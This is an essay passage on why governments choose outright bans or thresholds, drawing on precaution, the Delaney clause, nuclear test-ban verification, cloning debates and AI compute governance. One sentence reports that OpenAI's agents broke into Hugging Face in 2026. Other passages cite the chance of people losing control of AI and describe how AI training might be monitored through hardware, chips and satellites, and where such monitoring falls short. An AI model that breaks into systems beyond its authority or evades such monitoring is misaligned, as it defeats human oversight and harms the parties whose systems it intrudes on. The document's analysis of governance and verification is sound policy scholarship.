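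In the example with L at 200, the benefits would have to be overstated by a factor of about two and a half before a ban became the better choice. Even an exaggeration that large is hard to rule out for basic research, because nobody can measure its value well.

People who warn of danger can exaggerate too. Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that critics of precaution often predict many false alarms. In 2007, Hansen and other researchers examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four met their definition. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that their criteria counted many highly uncertain risks as real. The study therefore shows that critics had called many risks false without proof, but not that the other 84 warnings were right.

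The second premise can become less true over time, as it has for training compute. If reviewers caught only five of the ten dangerous projects, the threshold would yield 990 − 5L. At L = 200 that is a loss of ten units, so a ban would be slightly better, even though the projects were no more dangerous than before. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators provide ways to change both the value of a threshold and what it measures. This answers the objection only if the changes happen as fast as the proxy becomes less accurate.

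The comparison also depends on how the two missed projects got through. If they were below the line, a ceiling at the same level would miss them too, and would also stop 42 harmless projects. But if they were above the line and reviewers wrongly approved them, a ceiling would stop all ten dangerous projects. It would then yield 950 units however large L was, and would do better than the reviews once L passed 18.5. A ceiling therefore appeals to people who trust the measurement more than the reviewers.

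### The precautionary case for a ban

Some people reject the third premise because a single missed project could be catastrophic. They often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has many versions. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* places them on a scale from weak ones that no reasonable person could oppose to strong ones that would transform regulation.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a strong precautionary principle only for "ruin", meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. It would require anyone proposing an activity that risks ruin to show with near-certainty that the activity is safe. For harm that stays local, it considers ordinary cost-benefit analysis sufficient.

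The first of their two main reasons is that ruin lasts forever, so the loss is effectively infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. In the worked example, L would be infinite and a perfect ban would always be better than the threshold.

The second reason is that small risks accumulate. A single one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may seem acceptable, but after 10,000 such risks the chance that ruin has occurred is about 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent.

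The first argument applies to bans too, because no real ban is perfect. If a ban left a one in a billion chance that somebody would cause ruin illegally, its expected cost would also be infinite, so the calculation would give no reason to prefer it to the threshold. A ban might also stop research that would have prevented a different catastrophe, such as a pandemic. Regulators would still have to compare the probability of ruin under each policy.

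The second argument holds even if losses are finite. Suppose that each of the two missed projects has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin. The risk of ruin is about one in 5,000 in a single year but nearly 2 per cent over a century. A regulator who judges each project separately could approve them all without noticing the field's total risk.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that a good safety record proves little, because evidence of ruin arrives too late to act on. The warning is fair, but it makes their judgements hard to correct. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, even though farmers had already grown them commercially for nearly 20 years. Yet they considered the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. People who disagree about which dangers could spread everywhere will apply the same principle to different technologies.

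In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) discusses a similar rule, under which regulators choose the policy with the least bad worst case. Sunstein calls the rule "a terrible idea" in general, but finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones. Another is that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein considers this second situation real and possibly relevant to AI.

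Even then, eliminating the worst case can mean giving up an enormous gain. That could be true of a precautionary ban on advanced AI, though a ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which compares scenarios of economic growth and extinction, reports that its results are "extremely sensitive" to how averse humanity is to risk. Two governments that agree on the probabilities could therefore still disagree about whether L is large enough to justify a ban.

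### Work that moves abroad or underground

The example assumes that a ban stops all the work. Suppose instead that one dangerous project continues in secret or in another country. The ban then results in a loss of L, and the threshold is better until L reaches 987, twice the earlier figure. If two dangerous projects continue, the threshold is better however large L is, because the ban prevents no more harm than the threshold does and gives up the benefits. These figures ignore any value the hidden work might have.

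A threshold can also drive work away, but it gives most scientists little reason to leave, since 950 of the 1,000 projects need no review. Supporters of a ban can answer that hidden projects have trouble raising money and recruiting staff, so fewer dangerous projects may survive a ban than a lenient review. To make their case under the formula, they must show that the ban would let through fewer dangerous projects than the threshold does.

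For AI, the fear is that a rival will catch up while the leader waits. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any advance by more than 12 months. In the paper's scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The chance that people permanently lose control of AI during those 18 months is 75 per cent.

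To meet the cap, safety research must halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed rate, this would take all of a company's computing power for at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet the cap within the 30 months.

Under one policy that could keep them, the company first pauses development and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the original development path on the larger computers it has by then, and uses the spare capacity for more safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

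The scenario uses forecasters' judgements because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Its result still shows that a pause is worth only as much as the research people do during it. The remaining 8 per cent is also not far below the 10 per cent risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, so the policy would not satisfy everyone who wants a ban.

### Learning under a rule that can change

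A threshold can let regulators learn about a danger while the work continues. Suppose that L is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000. If regulators could learn nothing more about L, a permanent ban would be better, because a threshold would lose 113 units a year on average. Suppose instead that one year's experience would reveal the true value. Legislators could then keep the threshold if L was 100, gaining 787 units a year, or switch to a ban if it was 1,000. From the second year on, society would gain 393.5 units a year on average, which more than makes up for the first year's loss.

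If the higher value were 10,000, society would lose 9,113 units on average in the first year and need 24 more years to make up the loss. Society also couldn't use the lesson if nobody survived the first accident.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes this learning by doing from learning by waiting. In the example, if scientists could discover L by other means during a one-year moratorium, society would avoid the first year's loss of 113 units. The pause on recombinant DNA experiments gave scientists time to plan safety measures, but much of the evidence that later led to looser rules came from experiments.

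Economists disagree about whether learning over time or learning through use matters more for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually when it can learn about the dangers over time. Gans (2024) replies that if people discover the harms only by using AI, faster adoption may be better, especially if they can reverse it.

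Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 paper allows for both kinds of learning. It concludes that the best protection against the worst case is a limit on how far developers can scale up a technology in each period, which regulators revise as evidence arrives. Below the limit, developers can still slow down if they discover a danger. The limit stops them if they want to scale up further than is good for society. The proof assumes that regulators can enforce the limit perfectly, so the result may not hold if developers can evade it.

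Their earlier paper explains why the limit has to be firm. When harm is rare but extreme, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, each year without a disaster makes developers more confident, and they may continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. A tax on research might not stop them, but a firm limit would.

The same problem affects the paper's view of recent history. In June 2026, it described the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments as seeming premature in hindsight, since stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows how quickly a reassuring record can change, though it does not prove that the letter was right.

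### Zero as a number: the Delaney clause

A ban might cost less to run than a threshold because nobody has to choose a number. The Delaney clause, added to American food law in 1958, is a test case. It forbids the Food and Drug Administration from approving any food additive "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", however small the dose or the risk. Congress extended the rule to colourings in 1960.

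The clause did not cover every cancer-causing chemical in food. A 1954 law already let officials set tolerances for pesticides on crops by weighing the danger against the need for an adequate food supply. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) quotes a congressman who argued that farmers used pesticides "from necessity and not by choice", whereas witnesses described many additives as optional. A residue within the legal limit on a raw crop could also remain in processed food.

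Congress set tolerances where it saw a large benefit and a limit of zero where it saw little, which fits the cost argument. But the council found that haste also contributed. A House committee had finished its bill without the clause, then added it within about two weeks to win Congressman James Delaney's support.

A limit of zero seemed practical partly because chemists could not detect very small amounts. Merrill (1988), a former chief counsel of the FDA, writes in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* that laboratories in the mid-1950s usually reported pesticide residues below 0.05 parts per million as zero. By 1979, chemists could measure amounts of some chemicals up to ten million times smaller than in 1930. FDA researchers surveying food in the early 1980s found 60 chemicals, 39 of them at levels that their predecessors would probably have missed.

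Further testing also revealed more substances that caused cancer in animals, including natural ones in charred meat and mouldy peanuts. The FDA avoided some absurd results by interpreting "food additive" narrowly. For example, it decided that industrial pollutants in fish were not additives because they served no purpose in the food.

Rules for farm animals had an explicit exception. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, explains that farmers could use a cancer-causing drug if an approved test found "no residue" in the meat. The limit therefore depended on the test's sensitivity, and a more sensitive test could make meat illegal even if it contained the same amount of the drug as before.

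By the 1980s, the FDA was in effect applying a threshold instead of the law's ban on additives that cause cancer, allowing those that posed a cancer risk of no more than one in a million. In 1986 it approved two colourings for external use, with estimated maximum risks of one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals the next year. The judges accepted that the risks might be trivial, but found that the law made no exception for trivial risks. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the ban and instead required a reasonable certainty that they would cause no harm.

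The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a food dye, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. According to the FDA (2025), the cancer resulted from a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and the available evidence did not support claims that the dye endangered people. Food companies have until January 2027 to replace it.

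Supporters of the Delaney Clause can fairly say that it protects the FDA from pressure to tolerate a profitable carcinogen. Its critics object that it prevents the agency from using what scientists have learned since 1958. After the FDA withdrew several synthetic flavours under the clause in 2018, the flavour industry suggested revisiting it, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform*.

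A ban on any trace of a chemical has a threshold even if the law does not state one, because regulators can enforce it only against amounts their instruments can detect. A total ban is simpler for cloning, because a doctor either places a cloned embryo in a woman or does not.

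## Whether verification decides the choice

Another possible explanation for the choice between bans and thresholds is that governments ban what they can check, and elsewhere accept a looser limit or sign nothing. A country that obeys an agreement while its rival secretly breaks it may end up weaker than if it had never signed. Rival governments cannot freely inspect each other's laboratories the way food inspectors can take a sample from a shop.

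### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), tested how the difficulty of checking affects arms control. The first of their theory's two variables, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look different, whether countries make and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders can't tell its purpose without going inside.

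The second variable, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use makes it riskier to admit inspectors, because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that would help an enemy. Inspectors looking for armed drones in a drone factory may also learn how the country makes its other drones and the power systems in its commercial products. Inspectors at a nuclear plant would learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

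| Military and civilian uses | Use of the technology | Expected result | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreement possible with restricted inspections or none | 16 | Warships, aircraft |
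| Hard to tell apart | Wide | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | 5 | Cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and divided some of them into periods, for a total of 29 episodes. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral.

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that became easier or harder to verify while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections,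 and the two countries agreed on limits.

Weapons in space became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American intelligence could tell armed satellites from scientific ones. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

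The scoring is less convincing in the middle categories, where almost any result fits. The study counts both nuclear technology and early missiles as strong support, the first because governments accepted inspections and the second because governments did not. It also counts motor vehicles, although it lists no attempt to limit them.

The study considers biological weapons in two periods. It classifies biotechnology before 1953 as hard to distinguish but narrow in use, which fits the Geneva Protocol's ban on the most visible activity, use in war. Civilian industry adopted the technology widely after the discoveries in molecular biology that began in 1953, so the study moves it to the dead zone. Governments still agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe call the treaty flawed because of its verification problems and count it as moderate support for their theory.

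That fairly describes how the treaty worked, but the theory predicted that agreements in this category would fail, and this one came into force. The placement is also questionable because chemical and later biological weapons receive identical scores, for narrow military use and wide civilian use, yet only the biological weapons go into the dead zone. The article justifies the placement of chemical weapons by their narrow military role, but biological weapons also had a narrow military role.

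The study explains whether agreements arise and how the parties check them, but it bears only indirectly on whether they choose a ban or a limit. Vaynman and Volpe say in an online appendix that they grouped different types of agreement together. Bans and limits both appear in the same category. Warships and laser weapons are easy to distinguish and widely used, but governments limited the tonnage of battleships in 1922 and later banned lasers designed to blind people permanently.

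A ban can be easier to check than a limit. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Once both countries had destroyed these missiles, finding a single one would have proved a violation, whereas a limit would have required counting them all. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) find in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that complete bans have generally succeeded more often than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Most of the failed limits they cite, such as those on submarines and bombing, applied during wars, when militaries had the strongest reasons to break them.

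### Three treaties on nuclear tests

The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests fits well with the claim that verification decides how governments regulate. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries had a good chance of detecting them without entering the tester's territory, but allowed them underground. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, President John Kennedy settled for this partial ban because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resisted on-site inspections.

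In 1974 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 150 kilotons for underground weapon tests, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty in 1976 set the same ceiling for individual peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals, because nobody could tell one from a weapon test. The 1976 treaty also let each country send observers to the other's largest group explosions.

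The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any yield. It has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not.

A total ban and a ceiling pose different verification problems. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides the work into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. Explosions near a ceiling of 150 kilotons are easy to detect and identify, and the arguments were about yield. Under a total ban nobody has to estimate the yield, but monitors must find very small explosions and distinguish them from earthquakes and mine blasts. They can enforce the ban only down to the smallest explosion their instruments can detect, just as inspectors can enforce a ban on a chemical in food only down to the smallest trace they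 can measure.

### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth that seismic stations can record thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists measure the size of the first waves to arrive, adjust for distance and average the results from many stations to get a magnitude. They then convert magnitude into yield by comparing it with past explosions of known size. The general formula appears in an account by van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*:

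M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants based on earlier tests. The bias correction accounts for the geology of the test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the seismic waves, so the same explosion registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, but the formula for Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

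The American values of A and B were secret. For illustration, let A be 4.15, B be 0.75 and the correction for the Soviet site be 0.3. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a test exactly at the ceiling would register

M = 4.15 + (0.75 × 2.18) + 0.3 ≈ 6.1

In 1974 American experts considered their seismic estimates of a test's yield accurate to within a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton test, 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190. The range is wide because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, so doubling the yield in this example raises the magnitude by only 0.23.

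A wrong bias correction does more damage than random error because it shifts every estimate in the same direction. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific advisers recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. In one example, half the correction would make a lawful 150-kiloton test look like one of about 240 kilotons. Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and van der Vink and Paine attribute these accusations to the reduced correction.

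The uncertainty also protected a cheat less than it seemed to. A 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of registering at 150 kilotons or below, and about the same chance of registering above 600. Seismologists could have reduced the uncertainty by combining three independent kinds of wave measurement. If each was accurate to within a factor of two, the combination would have been accurate to within a factor of 1.5, or 100 to 225 kilotons for a test at the 150-kiloton ceiling.

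### Who chose 150 kilotons

Accounts conflict on how the two governments settled on 150 kilotons. According to van der Vink and Paine, the director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because the Defense Secretary insisted. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev reports hearing from Kissinger's former deputy that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons, that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister had agreed on 200, and that Nixon had then held out for 150.

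In both accounts, the ceiling came from bargaining over what the armed forces needed to test, not from the limits of seismology. American experts thought they could readily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons from outside the Soviet Union. In a position paper, the American defence department and nuclear weapons agency (DoD and AEC, 1974) asked for a treaty that left room to modernise the country's nuclear forces. By then, Timerbaev writes, both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads. The two countries also delayed the ceiling until 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested prototypes with two to seven times the yield it would allow.

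Verification had more influence on the treaty's structure. Soviet agencies wanted a sliding scale that would have allowed one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on. Timerbaev's delegation dropped this partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than the Soviet Union would accept. A single limit was easier to check, and easier to defend to other countries than permission for megaton tests.

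Why the two countries chose a ceiling rather than a total ban is less clear. In 1974, according to *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, the United States publicly supported a total ban but insisted on on-site inspections, while the Soviet Union offered only monitoring from outside. That disagreement fits the claim that verification decides the choice. But *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) reports that by the 1980s the Reagan administration, supported by the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the weapons laboratories, rejected a total ban as undesirable for the foreseeable future, an objection that better seismology could not have answered.

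President Ronald Reagan wanted to measure the yields of nuclear tests with CORRTEX, in which the shock wave from a test crushes a cable buried about ten metres away. Somebody has to install the cable before the explosion, so the method can't find a secret test and would be no use under a total ban. A former Pentagon official wrote that some colleagues had regarded its limitations as "virtues", because work on it would delay a total ban. When the United States and the Soviet Union tried the system together in Nevada in 1988, it measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the ceiling. Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield.

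Van der Vink and Paine conclude from this history that the main obstacle to a total ban was American unwillingness to stop testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a ban, but the former official's account is harder to dismiss as partisan. The events before 1996 also suggest that politics mattered more than verification. The Cold War ended, the last Soviet test took place in October 1990, and Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992. Monitoring had also improved, with seismic stations operating inside the Soviet Union since 1986, but this had gone on for years without producing a ban.

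### Promises that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest counterexample to the claim that verification decides the choice, because it is a total ban without inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth list several other bans without formal verification, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the Geneva Protocol of 1925. These two fit the claim better than they first appear, because an army under gas attack will notice and can retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that governments need some way to observe violations, but not necessarily inspections.

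A hidden stock of anthrax is much harder to observe. The United States accepted that risk because it did not think it needed such weapons to answer an attack. The need for verification therefore depends on how much a country expects to lose if others cheat. This also helps explain why governments ban human cloning at home without inspecting clinics abroad. Secret cloning in a foreign clinic would not put a country with a ban at a military disadvantage.

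AI companies' capability thresholds are a different kind of counterexample, because the companies adopted them without outside enforcement. A company can benefit from such a promise even if its rivals don't make one, for example by reassuring customers or legislators. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies contain escape clauses about competitors, which make sense for companies that cannot verify what their rivals do.

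Outside checks on these companies raise the same conflict between detection and disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe describe for weapons. For example, Anthropic redacted the evidence behind METR's estimate.

### What inspectors could check about AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Outsiders can't easily tell a military system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, and both armies and businesses are likely to use AI for many tasks. They suggest that governments regulate observable behaviour rather than the technology itself. But governments would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

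A ceiling on all large training runs would avoid part of this problem. Inspectors would not need to know whether a model was meant for military or civilian use, because the same limit would apply to both, as it did to weapon tests and peaceful explosions under the nuclear treaties. But inspectors would still have to enter data centres full of commercial secrets, and the ceiling would stop useful civilian models as well as dangerous ones.

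Inspectors who know about a training run can estimate its compute fairly well. If they knew how many chips had run and for how long, but not how busy the chips had been, they might be wrong by a factor of two or three. Seismologists' estimates of nuclear test yields were about that accurate in 1974. The compute ceilings in draft AI treaties differ from one another by far more than a factor of three.

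It is harder to prove what the chips were doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI through its hardware. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Power use alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

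A more precise method would have developers save copies of a model at intervals during training and record which data they used in between. Inspectors would pick one interval, repeat the training from the saved copy and check that the result matched the next one. This could expose a false description of a declared run, but could not rule out other runs elsewhere. Ansari concludes that the method still needs research before governments could rely on it.

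Secure counters inside chips, which would record how many operations each chip performed, are also unfinished. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. The H100 can also run a program in a protected area and certify what it ran. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that this did not work across several chips at once, and the largest training runs use thousands.

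New chips are easier to track than computations because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or halt production if tracking failed.

Chips already in use leave a larger gap. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The buildings Epoch AI had identified held only 15 per cent of the total, though it had looked only for large sites.

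Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hotels and hospitals. One image classifier found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about the demand of 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. Small sites matter more as developers learn to train one model in several places. Some start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

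Hidden computing sites would be a problem for a ban on superintelligence as well as for a compute ceiling, because the draft treaties enforce the ban through a ceiling. Verification therefore affects how low governments can set the ceiling more than whether they choose a ban or a threshold. National triggers are easier to verify, because a government can order its own companies to open their records and fine those that lie.

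The tools a strict treaty would need may also arrive too late. Ansari cites estimates that secure counters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make new chips harder to track. Inspecting data centres in person requires no new technology, but governments would have to agree to let inspectors in.

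## Whether interests or moral condemnation decide the choice

The limits of inspection affect how strict a rule can be, but the history of nuclear testing suggests that governments mostly argue about what they want. Three political explanations of the choice between bans and thresholds build on this idea. In the interest explanation, legislators ban an activity when nobody powerful would lose by it, and settle for a threshold when somebody powerful would. In the moral explanation, they ban acts that people consider wrong in themselves, because a smaller amount would still be wrong. In the crisis explanation, the form of a rule depends on the event that prompted it and the legal tools officials already have.

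### Who would pay for a ban

According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the theory that industries "capture" their regulators was misguided, and in the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test it. In his own theory, Wilson analyzed policies by who bears the burden and who benefits.

| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's name for it | What tends to happen |
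|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Organised sides fight and bargain |
| A few | Nearly everyone | Entrepreneurial politics | Opponents win unless a campaigner or a scandal rouses the public |
| Nearly everyone | A few | Client politics | The group gets its way with little notice |
| Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Majoritarian politics | The policy passes if most people think it worthwhile |

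*Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* lists the closing of loopholes as a case of entrepreneurial politics. A ban on dangerous research usually belongs there too, because it makes everyone slightly safer while researchers lose a great deal, which gives them more reason to organise than the public has. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, describes Wilson's scheme as a way to classify changes in policy, so losses are measured against the present. If nobody does the research yet, hardly anyone loses from a ban.

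A threshold makes a rule cheaper for most of the people it might have affected. Smaller firms have little reason to oppose the rule if they all fall below the line. If the rule does cover some of them, the largest firms may welcome it because their small competitors can hardly afford to comply.

### The chemical industry on both sides

The American chemical industry opposed the Geneva Protocol's ban on chemical warfare but later helped write another ban. In August 1925, soon after diplomats agreed on the protocol, more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society declared it a menace to humanity and to national safety. They considered gas more humane than older ways of killing. According to NTI, lobbying by the industry and the Army's Chemical Warfare Service kept the protocol from a Senate vote. The United States did not join until 1975.

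*Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare* notes that senators blocked the protocol even though the public thought gas warfare immoral and the military doubted the value of gas weapons. This suggests that neither moral condemnation nor doubts about a weapon's usefulness are enough to secure a ban.

By 1997 the chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a record of hearings, includes a letter from board members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, who had concluded that the treaty's benefits "far outweigh the costs". Senator Joseph Biden credited the industry with helping to secure the treaty's thresholds and exemptions. The government expected about 2,000 American plant sites to file declarations, but more than 90 per cent would only have to complete a simple three-page form. Biden counted 11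 facilities that would face the Schedule 1 rules, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3. Oil refineries, plastics makers and breweries would have no duties.

Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee, objected that the association spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had argued that big companies cope easily with regulation and that this helps keep smaller ones out of the market. The association's president answered that a third of its members had sales below $100 million. Nine days later the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. The thresholds had helped the ban pass because they left most of the industry with little to lose.

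Wilson's scheme does not explain why the chemical makers changed sides. Karen Winzoski, in the Nonproliferation Review (2011), attributes the change largely to the industry's wish to repair its image after scandals such as Agent Orange, the toxic herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. If Winzoski is right, public condemnation gave companies an interest in the ban, so it is hard to separate the effect of interests from that of condemnation.

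### What other groups asked for

Biotechnology companies distinguished cloning a person from cloning cells. Their trade association, BIO (2001), wrote to President George W. Bush asking him to keep the voluntary moratorium on cloning people. BIO cited safety and ethics, but it also warned of a "public backlash" against its members' research. A ban on cloning babies would cost those companies nothing and might protect their business. When the House of Representatives voted that summer to ban research cloning as well, BIO called the vote a step backwards.

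Medical groups took the same position. The Alliance for Aging Research (2001) told Congress that, to its knowledge, "virtually every responsible scientific and health advocacy organization" opposed cloning a human being. The American Catholic bishops wanted the total ban, according to Doerflinger's testimony for them in *Prohibiton on Human Cloning* (2001). The White House wanted it too, and thought a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be unenforceable, according to BioCentury's *Bush wants therapeutic cloning ban*. The House voted 249 to 178 against an amendment to spare research, according to *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don't lock it just yet*.

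The interest explanation predicts only half of this outcome. Research cloning had organised defenders and, as expected, stayed legal. But no powerful group wanted to clone a baby, and Congress still passed no law against doing so, because opponents of embryo research refused to settle for a ban on that alone.

Elsewhere, the explanation based on interests mostly fits. Nixon gave up the germ weapons that the Pentagon's civilian leaders did not want and kept the chemical weapons they wanted. Hospitals and universities needed to handle anthrax and plague, and Congress let them register to do so. AI companies fought the release ban and shutdown rules in SB 1047, and California's later law left both out.

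Two episodes are hard to explain by interests. In 1974 Paul Berg and his colleagues asked for a moratorium on experiments they wanted to do. In 2026 the US government stopped funding dangerous gain-of-function research despite protests from microbiologists. Berg's group may have hoped to avoid harsher rules from outside, and the microbiologists may have had little power. But anyone who judges a group's power by whether it won can make interests explain every case.

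### Kass and the argument from repugnance

People who think an act is wrong in itself have no reason to set a threshold for it. Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known argument of this kind against cloning in 1997, a few months after the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep. In an expanded version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now accept some things that once disgusted them. But Kass thinks that in crucial cases disgust expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words.

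Kass's main comparison is incest between a father and daughter, even with consent. Some might object because of the genetic risk to any children, but most people would be horrified even without that risk. Few could fully explain why, but Kass thinks this is no reason to doubt their reaction. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who would dismiss widespread revulsion as timidity or superstition.

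He also gives reasons, though he thinks reasons can make only part of the case. A cloned child would be a parent's twin, born years later, and would grow up being compared with the life that parent had already lived. Choosing a child's whole genetic make-up would turn having children into a kind of manufacture and give parents too much power over them. The first attempts would also be experiments on children who could not consent, so nobody could ethically find out whether cloning was safe.

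The safety argument supports only a temporary law, such as the one the National Bioethics Advisory Commission proposed. If cloning is wrong even when it is safe, that law could expire just when a permanent one is most needed.

Wilson, the theorist of interest groups, and Kass debated cloning in *The Ethics of Human Cloning* (1999). Both began by recoiling from it instinctively, but they arrived at different rules. Wilson thought that what matters to children is having two committed parents, however the children were conceived. He cited an English study in which parents who had used in vitro fertilisation or donated sperm did better on every measure of parenting than those who had conceived naturally.

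Wilson would have allowed cloning for married couples, with sharp limits on whose genes they could use, so that nobody could order a copy of a film star. He admitted he did not know how to draw those limits, and said he would support a ban if nobody could. Kass doubted that any limits would last. He argued that a society would no longer be the same if it tolerated even rare cloning, just as it would not be the same if it permitted slavery "on even a small scale".

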